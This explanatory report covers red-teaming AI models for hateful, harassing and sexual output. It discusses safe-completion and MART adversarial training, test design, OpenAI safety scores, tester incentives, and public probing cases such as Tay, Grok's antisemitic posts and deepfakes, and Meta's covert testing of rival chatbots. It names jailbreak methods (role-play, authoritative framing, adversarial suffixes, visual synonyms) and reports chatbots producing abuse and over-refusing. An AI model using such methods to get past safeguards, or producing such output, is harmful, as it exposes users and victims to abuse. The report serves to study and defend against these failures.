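Their method, safe completion, scores each answer for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product, *r* = *h* × *s*. With invented scores for the hiring question, it works like this:

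| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that older people can't learn | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Refuses without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Explains how to test any applicant's software skills | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Because the two scores are multiplied, an answer has to do reasonably well on both to earn a high reward. The safety score falls further for severe violations than for borderline ones. When the model can't safely do what the user asked, it can still earn a good reward by explaining why and suggesting an alternative.

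OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. They tested both models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, generating four answers to each. According to an automated grader, safe completion improved safety on hateful requests with clearly malicious intent, and on ambiguous requests generally. It also raised the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious requests by more than one point on a four-point scale.

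That last gain comes partly from how the grader measured helpfulness, since it gives flat refusals the lowest mark and the method trains models to avoid them. The human evaluation is better evidence that people like the result. Reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. But this evaluation covered only requests related to illegal behaviour, so it provides little evidence on whether people targeted by abuse would find the new answers less demeaning.

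Others seem to have moved in the same direction. Yuan's team notes that Anthropic reported preferring answers that were both helpful and within policy when it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive by adjusting the model's internal activity as the model writes. The two companies' accounts date from 2025 and concern models that have since been superseded, so they may not reflect how either company trains its models in late 2026.

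### Attacking the repaired model again

A model that has learned not to insult a 58-year-old office worker may still insult a 60-year-old driver. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, tried to find such gaps by training an attacker and its target in turns. They began with Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model and about 2,400 human-written prompts, 1,700 of which they used for training.

In each round, the attacker generated new prompts similar to ones that had worked before. Given our tester's message, it might produce one about a different job or an older applicant. The target answered, and two existing preference models scored its answers for safety and helpfulness. The prompts that drew unsafe answers became training examples for the attacker. The target was trained on those of its answers that scored well on both measures.

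The researchers required a good helpfulness score to keep the target model from becoming over-cautious. For instance, when prompted to write a tweet based on a stereotype about drug use in San Francisco, the model called the stereotype harmful and untrue and declined. The answer scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the researchers left it out of the training data. Excluding a reasonable reply seems a little harsh, but a model trained on thousands of similar refusals might refuse too often.

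The table shows the share of answers that the safety model considered violations.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own test prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompts from Anthropic's testers | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the attacker | Not reported | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

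In the second round, violations on both fixed tests fell by about a third, while the attacker's success rate rose slightly. A developer that looked only at the fixed tests would have overestimated how much safer the model was against someone who changes tactics. By the fourth round, about 90% of the attacker's attempts failed, which left too few successful prompts to train on. The researchers stopped there and suggested that people or other attack methods would have to find the remaining problems.

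Human reviewers found a smaller improvement than the safety model did. On the researchers' own test, the share of responses that the safety model judged harmful fell by 85%, from 31.4% to 4.8%, while the share that reviewers judged harmful fell by just over half, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The safety model had overstated the problem before training and understated it afterwards. Since the same model had chosen the training examples, the target had probably learned to avoid what that model marked as harmful as well as what people found harmful. The target's average helpfulness on the researchers' test also fell by 3% to 4% between the first and last rounds, though it hardly changed on another test.

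Ge's team also tried attacks that add a computed string of odd-looking text to a prompt. These worked best in the first round but became much less effective after one round of training. That training did little to protect the model against attacks in ordinary language. The researchers think the strings were easy for a model to recognise, so it could learn to resist them without learning much about harmful requests in general. A developer that trained on hundreds of such failures would fix a narrow weakness and might mistake that for a broad improvement.

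MART is three years old, and its attacks were single messages. *MTSA* later used MART as a baseline for training against multi-turn attacks, which are closer to how our tester got her result.

### Publishing the failures

Other people could also use the thousands of failures a developer has paid to collect. Ganguli and colleagues published theirs so that researchers could study attacks and build classifiers without paying for their own campaign. They followed the example of Xu's team, whose smaller dataset had proved useful.

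Testers' prompts were useful in later work. Constitutional AI used them as starting material, and Ge and colleagues, who developed MART, used 2,312 prompts from Anthropic's earlier work as a test. But a public test becomes less informative once developers train on it. Meta's Llama 2-Chat had a violation rate of only 0.7% on Anthropic's prompts, and Ge and colleagues point out that its training data included examples from the same collection.

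The same data can also make a model worse. Swapping the winning and losing answers in the preference loss produces a model that rewards abuse. Xu and colleagues showed how well a model can learn both kinds of reply. They trained one on replies labelled "safe" or "unsafe", then used the label to control which kind it produced. A classifier flagged 6.1% of its replies to Reddit discussions as offensive when the label was "safe" and 74.4% when it was "unsafe".

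Ganguli's team knew of this risk. They also worried that the conversations might upset readers or show attackers weaknesses in released systems, and that people might use the worst examples to embarrass the company. They consulted academics and representatives of three other companies, who mostly favoured publication, but the team regretted having to make the decision largely alone.

For offensive content, the case for publishing is fairly strong. People who want a hateful model already have plenty of material. In June 2022 a researcher trained one on posts from 4chan, a forum known for racist and sexist abuse, without needing red-teaming data. Publishing the hiring conversation would give a bigot very little, but it could help another developer notice that its own model gives the same advice. But a general method for getting past a model's safeguards may also work for obtaining dangerous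 instructions, so the developer should withhold it until it has repaired the weakness and warned others whose models may share it.

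## Using the failures as tests and in release decisions

After the repair, the developer needs to know whether the model still insults older workers, and whether the next version will. Resending the tester's original messages would check only one example, so the developer needs a test that covers the whole weakness and gives comparable results on every run.

### Turning one conversation into a test

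Red-teaming with outside experts is slow and expensive, so OpenAI tries to get repeatable tests out of it. Ahmad and colleagues write that testers contribute both the prompts and a judgement of the outputs. For the hiring conversation, the work might go like this:

1. The developer describes the failure in general terms: the model judged an applicant's ability to learn by age.
2. It writes variants that change the job, the age, the wording and how openly the user invites the insult. A language model can draft these, and a person removes any that no longer test the same weakness.
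3. It adds acceptable requests, such as how to train older staff, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.
4. It writes down what counts as a failure, with examples, and fixes the judge model, the judge's instructions and the number of times each prompt is sent.
5. It chooses which variants to train on and keeps the rest away from the people who train the model.

OpenAI did much of this for its DALL-E 3 image generator. Testers exploring freely had found ways to get sexually explicit images, self-harm imagery and pictures that could be used for misinformation. For some of these problems, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts based on the testers' own. In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it, so a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that language model had refused each bad request or rewritten it enough to comply with the policy.

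Scoring the text takes few resources, and nobody has to look at the pictures. But it could miss the innocent-sounding "visual synonyms" that testers used against an earlier DALL-E system, because the failure is visible only in the picture. A test based on that attack should score the finished image and keep varying the innocent objects, since a filter can easily block the testers' exact phrases without blocking other versions of the attack.

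Long conversations are harder to turn into tests. The hiring chatbot insulted older workers only in its third reply. The developer can replay the first two exchanges and score the new model's third reply, but the new model is then continuing from replies the old one wrote. Alternatively, another model can play the user and respond to whatever the chatbot writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such tests for mental health and self-harm. They score every reply, whereas OpenAI's standard tests score only the last. Tests with a simulated user are more realistic, though no two models face exactly the same conversation.

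### Keeping the test out of training

A regression test checks that an old fault hasn't come back and can reasonably include conversations the model was trained on. A held-out set contains only attempts not used in training, so it can show whether a repair works on new ones. If a developer uses the same attempts for both purposes, a high score may mean only that the model has learned how to respond to those attempts.

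Splitting the attempts at random leaves close variants of the training prompts in the test. Suppose a developer writes ten variants of each of 40 failures and puts a random half of the 400 into training. For any variant left in the test, the chance that none of the other nine variants of the same failure went into training is about one in 500 (0.5⁹). The developer should instead put all the variants of 20 failures into training and all the variants of the other 20 into the test.

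OpenAI also held out an attacker when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Attacking models wrote a fixed set of prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models, and half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. In the moderate violence category, Astra refused 94.7% of the attacks, compared with 21.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't report the two halves separately, but even if Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attacker, it must have refused about 89% of those from the unfamiliar one.

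The gap between the two models is probably larger than the real improvement, because the attackers had practised on older models. OpenAI acknowledges that low scores for those models are expected. A new model with equally serious but different weaknesses would also look better on such a test.

A held-out set loses some of its value each time the developer uses it to choose between versions. Imagine ten versions that all fail 5% of the time. In 200 attempts, each should fail about ten times, but the luckiest will typically fail only five or six times. A developer who picks that version will think the failure rate has roughly halved, when it is still 5%. The developer should keep another set for the final decision and use it as rarely as possible.

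### Why a fixed test wears out

As models improve, they pass nearly everything in an old test, and the few remaining failures can't distinguish a good model from a slightly better one. OpenAI found that its standard tests for disallowed content had become "relatively saturated". It added Production Benchmarks, for which it chose difficult conversations that resemble real use and that its existing models weren't yet handling well.

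A test can also go out of date while it is still difficult for models. Ahmad and colleagues warn that products often change after a campaign, so its findings may no longer describe the system people are using. A test written for text won't show how a model behaves once it can produce speech. Reusing datasets can also spread their blind spots. Ten of the 22 practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reused existing datasets, along with the categories of harm others had chosen.

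Replacing a test makes progress harder to follow. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant a score of 82.7% on hateful content in May 2026, but in August it listed the original GPT-5.5 Instant at 100%. The model's score for gore fell from 70.3% to 60.4%. OpenAI warns readers not to compare figures from different system cards directly, because its policies, graders and datasets change. A developer can keep some continuity by running both the old and new tests on the same models for one release, then keeping the old test as a regression check.

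Every model listed scored 100%, 98.2% or 96.5% for hate in August. These scores match a test of 57 conversations with zero, one or two failures, although a larger test could also produce them. If the test was that small, each failure lowered the score by nearly two points.

### What OpenAI reports about hate, harassment and sexual content

The table compares each new model with an earlier one on the same test. For difficult prompts, each score is the share of answers that didn't break OpenAI's policy on hate. The models were tested without any safeguards outside the model itself.

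| Date of card | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking, 88.3% | GPT-5.1 Thinking, 83.9% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, 80.6% | GPT-5.1 Instant, 89.7% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, 94.3% | GPT-5.5, 86.8% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant, 90.4% | GPT-5.5 Instant, 82.7% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant (June update), 96.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 98.2% |

The newer model did worse in three of these five comparisons. Some of the differences may be due to chance, but a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be less hateful. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety tests. Astra scored lower on hateful requests that combined text and pictures, though the drop wasn't statistically significant.

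These scores are a poor measure of how often ordinary users encounter abuse. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Thinking a score of 79.0% on difficult prompts about harassment, so about one answer in five broke the harassment policy. For ordinary use, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the same model's outputs would comply with that policy, so about one in 2,100 would break it before any other safeguard was applied. Developers can use the first figure to find weaknesses and the second to estimate how many people those weaknesses affect.

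OpenAI tests its image generators with their safeguards switched on. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests of two new models, Sunburst and Flare, using prompts written to produce forbidden images.

| Outcome | Sunburst | Flare | ChatGPT Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content: safe image | 10.4% | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Sexual content: blocked | 89.1% | 84.5% | 87.6% |
| Sexual content: unsafe image shown | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
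| Hate: safe image | 87.7% | 89.5% | 82.7% |
| Hate: blocked | 11.9% | 10.1% | 16.9% |
| Hate: unsafe image shown | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

Sunburst showed unsafe sexual images a quarter as often as the older system, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the share of unsafe images shown. The percentages for sexual content fit a test of 193 prompts in which the three systems showed one, two and four such images. With one failure in 193, the true rate could be nearly 3%. Protection against sexual images also comes almost entirely from blocking, so a fault in the filters could matter a great deal. Hateful requests usually led to a harmless picture instead.

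OpenAI scored this test automatically and doesn't give the number of prompts or describe any human testers. It also used to check whether images fit categories of forbidden content, and now judges their risk of real harm. That may well be an improvement, but without examples outsiders can't tell which images OpenAI now considers too risky. Ahmad and colleagues had suggested that developers could disclose who the testers were, which versions they tested and which findings influenced decisions.

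The tests of text also have gaps. The fixed set of jailbreak prompts used to test GPT-6 Astra covers biology, violence and cyberattacks, but not hate, harassment or sexual content. The smaller GPT-6 Luna resisted jailbreaks much better than earlier models, but OpenAI cautions that some of its higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well. Google's count of its content red-teaming exercises shows how much testing it did but not how often its models failed.

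### When a finding changes a release

OpenAI has responded to bad results in different ways. It strengthened DALL-E's safeguards against visual synonyms before release. When it moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, the new model scored 91.4% for sexual content, down from 97.0% for the model it replaced, and OpenAI added a safeguard outside the model to prevent graphic erotic content. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, OpenAI's published score for harassment fell from 81.5% to 74.7%, and the scores for hate and sexual content also fell. OpenAI called these slight regressions, released the model and said it was working on improvements. It doesn't mention delaying a release in its descriptions of any of these findings.

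Adding a filter is a reasonable way to avoid delaying a release, provided somebody tests the filter too. Releasing a model before fixing it is harder to defend when the failure is harassment, because users may be insulted in the meantime. But the new model may be safer in other ways, and GPT-5.1 Thinking's drop was measured on unusually difficult prompts.

A developer can limit this sort of argument by setting a threshold before it sees the results. Suppose it will release a model only if it is 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 2% of attempts. With 300 attempts, it can accept at most one failure. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would miss that target in about 44% of tests, so the developer would often hold back a good model. With 1,000 attempts, it can accept up to 12 failures, and the same model would almost always pass. Severe failures, such as threats against a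 named person, need a separate rule because a single one may justify stopping the release.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that people outside the company should set the thresholds, and that red-teaming needs some form of accountability for the risks it uncovers. Otherwise the people who want to release the model can also decide that its failures are acceptable.

### Deadlines and authority

*Organization Matters* shows how this can happen through 17 interviews, mostly with testers, engineers and researchers in China. Eleven participants described testing that began only after the software had been built, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding can mean expensive changes and a missed deadline. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that they should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later.

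Testers also had little power inside their organisations. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Testers' findings are harder to accept when the flaw is deeper. The outsourced tester whose managers stopped his attacks on a weather product had found a way into its underlying systems that the defenders could not fix.

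One participant said that testing for AI-generated pornography had passed from men to women at her company. Men who disliked the work moved to other jobs or left, while managers thought women were more "stable" and less likely to quit. This could leave the people who know most about a model's sexual content with little influence over its release.

Companies could also satisfy the rules without looking very hard for harm. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat them. The expert also recalled a manager telling testers not to bother with attacks already described online because the engineers would have fixed them, an assumption that regression tests are meant to check. An engineer at an online shopping company said that being the safest would hurt customers' experience, so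 the company would aim to be "the second least" compliant and avoid regulators' attention.

The researchers recruited participants through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half of them had less than a year of red-teaming experience. The study mostly presents the testers' side, and some of the products had little to do with offensive content. It can't show how often companies ignore findings, but it describes several believable ways they do. Its main recommendations are to start testing earlier and to study what actually harms users. Early testing would help most with flaws in a product's basic design, but a late round is still necessary because the final version may behave differently.

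Outside standards can give testers some support. One participant's team tested a virtual try-on app that at first fell short of Apple's App Store requirements. This put the team under a lot of pressure, but it also meant the product director couldn't simply declare the results good enough.

### What public rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to carry out and document adversarial testing. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing it. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show compliance. The code names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Offensive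 content isn't one of them, although developers must also consider other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order that told NIST to write red-teaming guidelines. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI covers hateful, degrading and abusive content and recommends red-teaming, but it is voluntary. Ofcom's 2024 paper on red-teaming is also advice. A developer that tests thoroughly for weapons and barely at all for racist abuse could therefore meet much of this guidance.

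## Organised testing compared with public probing

In public probing, users, journalists or hobbyists make unorganised attempts to get a released model to fail. Far more people take part than any organised campaign could recruit, and some of the best-known cases of offensive output came to light this way.

### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter. Within hours it began repeating users' racist and political remarks, and then it produced its own, as eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes. Some users had asked it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

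A Microsoft spokesperson first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". A day later Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post and said that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. He wrote that the company had run user studies and stress tests and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked this kind.

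Microsoft tested Tay, though apparently not against a crowd of hostile people working together. Most of the campaigns described so far have the same gap, because each tester works alone in a private conversation. A developer that plans to let a chatbot post in public should have a group of testers attack it at the same time and share what works.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly from an account on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, a few days after Musk promised that an update would improve its answers, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. It also suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. X deleted some of the posts several hours later, according to an AFP report in ARY News' *xAI apologizes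 for Grok's offensive posts* (2025).

xAI's first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), announced a block on hate speech before Grok posts and credited X's millions of users with helping the company find problems quickly. A longer apology followed that weekend. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces most of it. The apology blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours, in which old code made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI said that it had removed the code and restructured the system, and that it would publish Grok's new system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation). It again thanked the users who had reported the abuse.

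The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* attributes the fault to an outdated instruction in the system prompt, which led Grok to copy the tone and context of the posts it was answering. Musk had said that Grok was too eager to please and too easily manipulated. Both explanations can be true, since a bot that copies the posts it answers is easy to manipulate, but Musk's puts more of the blame on users.

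xAI said that the fault had nothing to do with the underlying language model. That is a convenient thing for a company selling the model to say, and outsiders can't easily check it. If it is right, though, no amount of red-teaming the model alone would have found the problem. Testers would have needed the live configuration, with its current instructions, replying to real extremist threads. A developer should therefore repeat its regression tests when it changes the instructions, even if the model stays the same.

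### Grok's sexualised images

A second, worse Grok scandal followed in late 2025 and early 2026, when people on X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people and it produced sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample of posts and counted sexualised images that appeared to show children, so "at least" is too strong, although nobody disputes that the problem was large.

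Most of these users wanted the pictures, which the product supplied, and weren't probing for a weakness. The failure came to light because the pictures became public, which harmed the victims.

X's first public response concentrated on the users. Its safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 12 January 2026 Ofcom opened a formal investigation, a date given in Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. In the same week X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The regulator called X's changes a "welcome development" but kept the case open, as the law firm CMS notes in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

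Ofcom's investigation was still open in October, when the regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people in pictures took effect. Regulators were much slower than the users who caused the scandal, and they may be unable to act against some other chatbots. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside the UK's Online Safety Act.

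An organised campaign could have found this failure before release, because undressing someone in a photograph is an obvious thing to try with an image editor. Testers would have had to use lawful substitutes for images of children. Vergnolle cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users, according to an outside estimate.

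### Why people probe without being asked

The people who caused these scandals are only part of the public that tests AI systems. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave and openly shared the results. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The participants included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Some did this work for a living, but most did it in their own time.

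Most of them did it for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Many were curious what the models could do, and some described losing an hour or two to a question they hadn't meant to explore. One practised improvisational comedy and treated posting outputs and answering the replies as a performance.

Status was another motive. Many mentioned the social credit they got for a good post, and one had reached about 100,000 people with a pop song that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of Chaucer. Others hoped someone would hire them.

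Many were also worried about harm. One wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't have the technology under control, and that a clever opponent could make it break down immediately. This is close to protest, though Inie and colleagues class it as concern about harm.

Not every participant considered offensive content a priority. One doubted that anyone should care if an AI says racist things. Another thought that polite output was commercially important for customer service but of little theoretical interest. The games that participants described, such as getting a model to suggest crimes or explain how to raise the dead, mostly did not involve demeaning anyone. A developer that relied on hobbyists would probably hear a lot about spectacular tricks and much less about the small insults that members of a minority notice.

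Several interviewees distinguished between harming oneself and harming others. One argued that it hardly matters if someone goads a private chatbot into being rude and nobody else sees the answer, but that it does matter when people can trick a social media bot into insulting somebody else. Inie and colleagues also distinguish between harm that the user was looking for and harm that the user did not seek. One participant was testing a counselling model with fairly ordinary problems when it suggested suicide. Grok's antisemitic posts were serious by both standards, because they reached people who had neither asked for them nor taken part in the conversation.

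The study covers a small and particular group. The researchers started with the most active people in online discussions and asked them to recommend others. They approached twelve people who weren't men, and only four agreed to take part. People who use jailbreaks to harass someone are unlikely to agree to an interview, so the finding that this community is not malicious applies only to those who share their methods openly.

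### How the two compare

| | Organised testing | Public probing |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Often thousands of attempts | Potentially every user, for as long as the product is available |
| Diversity | Depends on recruitment | Wide among users, narrower among those who publish attacks |
| Records | Can include every attempt | Mostly screenshots of successes |
| What the results represent | The attempts that testers were asked to make | Whatever people found worth sharing |
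| Harm to bystanders | Usually little | Sometimes severe |
| Path to a fix | Direct, but the developer can quietly ignore a finding | Depends on someone noticing, and can be very fast |

The difference in scale matters most for rare failures. Suppose a chatbot produces a particular insult once in a million conversations. A campaign of 38,961 attempts, the size of Anthropic's in 2022, would have about a 4% chance of producing it if the attempts resembled ordinary use. A service with ten million conversations a day would produce it about ten times daily. Testers do better than this comparison suggests because they deliberately try to provoke failures, but they can only search where they think failures might occur.

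The public's findings are much harder to turn into a failure rate, because people rarely post attempts that produced nothing offensive, and they are more likely to post a shocking answer than a mildly patronising one. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed kept no structured records of their prompts or the outputs, and many thought they should. One described their notes as "kind of a jumbled mess". Another estimated that the active community on Twitter was at most a dozen people, who developed each other's ideas, so many similar screenshots may have a single origin.

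This informal community has still been useful to developers. Professional testers told Inie and colleagues that they had started with an academic framework, then went back to building their tools in much the same way as people on Twitter. Sharing attacks also lets other people use them. One interviewee explained an attack to a friend, who tried it on a website that generates children's stories, and the site produced pictures of beheadings.

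The two approaches also lead to different decisions. Offensive output that becomes public puts pressure on a company that a confidential finding doesn't. Users' attacks led Microsoft to withdraw Tay within a day. All six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024 found problematic behaviour, but none led a developer to withhold a model. The exercises may still have been useful, because developers can repair a model before release, and the six were only those with public reports.

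### Public events

Public red-teaming events try to recruit testers as varied as a released product's users while keeping the structure of a campaign. The largest early one took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. In the White House article *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind.

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people, including 220 community college students, attacked eight language models. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* gives the organisers' totals as 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages, or about eight conversations per person and nine messages per conversation. The 21 challenges were arranged on a *Jeopardy!*-style board. KQED reported that participants earned 50 points for eliciting bias against a group and 20 for eliciting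 a false claim about a historical politician.

Even an event of this size covers each combination of model and challenge fairly thinly. Eight models and 21 challenges make 168 combinations, so each would have received about 104 conversations if participants had spread themselves evenly, which they didn't. The higher score for bias doesn't seem to have made it the favourite subject, since hate and bias made up only a small part of the sample that Weidinger and colleagues compared with their own conversations.

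OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) presents the organisers' main findings. The most successful methods, such as asking for a story or a role-play, were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. This makes them hard to block without also blocking people writing fiction. People who wrote with authority, even when wrong, could get a model to agree with them. The organisers concluded that ordinary users might do the same by accident when they tell a chatbot their opinions to give it context.

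When participants wrote something aggressive, the models usually matched its harmfulness and occasionally calmed the conversation down. The organisers say that the models "did not further radicalize users". That seems too strong, because according to Feffer and colleagues each participant could complete only one short session. Such a contest could show whether a model's replies escalated, but hardly how months of hostile conversations would affect someone's views.

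The data also help developers less than one would expect from the numbers. The organisers didn't label the outputs by company. Of the eight systems, some were research models with little safety training, while others had extra safeguards. A reader can learn how language models in general tended to fail, but not whose model was worst or whether anyone repaired it.

According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, participants in the next year's event had to find flaws missing from the model card, the document in which a developer describes what a model should do. These findings were more useful than isolated tricks because the developer could act on them by correcting the card, even if it couldn't immediately fix the model.

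### Bug bounties

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security faults, but offensive output has fitted badly into these schemes. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded reports about the content of the model's answers, including jailbreaks that made the model say bad things. OpenAI reasoned that such problems are rarely separate bugs that an engineer can fix directly. In October 2025, Google announced a bounty for AI products that also excluded content problems and told users to report them through the product. Anthropic offered money for general jailbreaks in 2024, but focused on those that revealed dangerous knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks.

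Public bounties call for caution because they invite the same duplicates and disputes as bonuses for testers. But bounties for finding social harms are possible if the target is narrow. In 2021 Twitter paid prizes for evidence of bias in the software that cropped its users' pictures. Like Snap with its list of forbidden images, Twitter decided in advance what it would pay for.

Users can report almost anything through a feedback button, but they rarely receive payment, credit or an answer. Those who find an insult they consider important may well get a faster response by posting it publicly.

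### Journalists as testers

Journalists plan their tests and usually keep better records than hobbyists. They also choose newsworthy targets. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* found that Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with users who said they were minors. Some of the bots used the voices of celebrities who, according to TechSpot, had received assurances that this wouldn't happen.

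Meta objected that the tests were manipulative and the use they described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Gizmodo's *Meta's AI Chatbots Can Have Sexual Conversations With Underage Users* reports that the company then cut off sexual role-play for accounts registered to minors and restricted explicit content in the licensed voices. Meta had a point about frequency, since a determined reporter's conversations don't show what most teenagers encounter. But the failure is serious enough that showing it can happen justifies fixing it.

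### Meta's tests of its rivals

A few months later, Meta was running similar tests on other companies' products. WIRED revealed the project in 2026, and The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* describes it in detail. Hundreds of contractors working through a firm called Covalen created fake accounts for users under 18, sent prompts and pictures to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, and recorded the replies in spreadsheets. One round, finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts, and the project was still active in April 2026.

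WIRED examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, and hundreds more were about eating disorders. At least 239, or about 6%, involved sex or romance, and others dealt with drugs, profanity and racial slurs. Many imitated a child in crisis. Two lawyers who reviewed examples said the material didn't amount to soliciting child sexual abuse material or illegal obscenity. However, a former contractor said colleagues had feared they might be producing or storing abuse material.

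Meta didn't deny the work. A spokesperson called testing and benchmarking chatbots to make them suitable for young people "a responsible, industry-standard practice", and said that Meta doesn't train its own models on such comparisons. But Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, one of the organisations behind the DEF CON event, said that a long project using fake children's accounts was outside what people usually mean by industry-standard evaluation. Chowdhury also warned that safety could become a cover for anticompetitive practices.

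All three rivals forbid this kind of testing in their terms of service. Character.AI said the project had broken its terms, and OpenAI said it was looking into the matter. Google said it hadn't approved the tests and that its own checks showed Gemini responding in line with its policies.

The disguise alone doesn't seem a decisive objection, because a tester who wants to know how a chatbot treats a 13-year-old has to appear to be 13, as the *Journal*'s reporters did. Meta's silence is harder to defend. According to The Next Web, it never told the companies behind the chatbots about the testing, so if any of the 45,000 prompts drew dangerous advice for a user posing as a child, the only people who could fix the problem didn't hear about it from Meta. The newspaper published its findings, and Meta changed its product. Meta's project had the budget and records of an organised campaign, but it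 protected users of the tested chatbots less than a newspaper article would have.

### Legal protection and shared reports

The terms that Meta ignored also restrict people with better motives. A university researcher who tries to get a chatbot to produce racist abuse may lose her account, and in some countries could face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, proposed that developers offer a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one is a promise not to sue people who test a developer's systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting what they find. The technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts, perhaps backed by letting universities vouch for researchers or by offering an independent appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

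It is hard to tell who is acting in good faith, because a harasser can claim to be doing research and send the same prompts as a researcher. How people handle the output is a better guide. Somebody who reports a failure promptly and keeps the images private, rather than posting them, is behaving like a tester. A rule of this kind would have excluded Meta's project unless Meta had told its rivals what it found.

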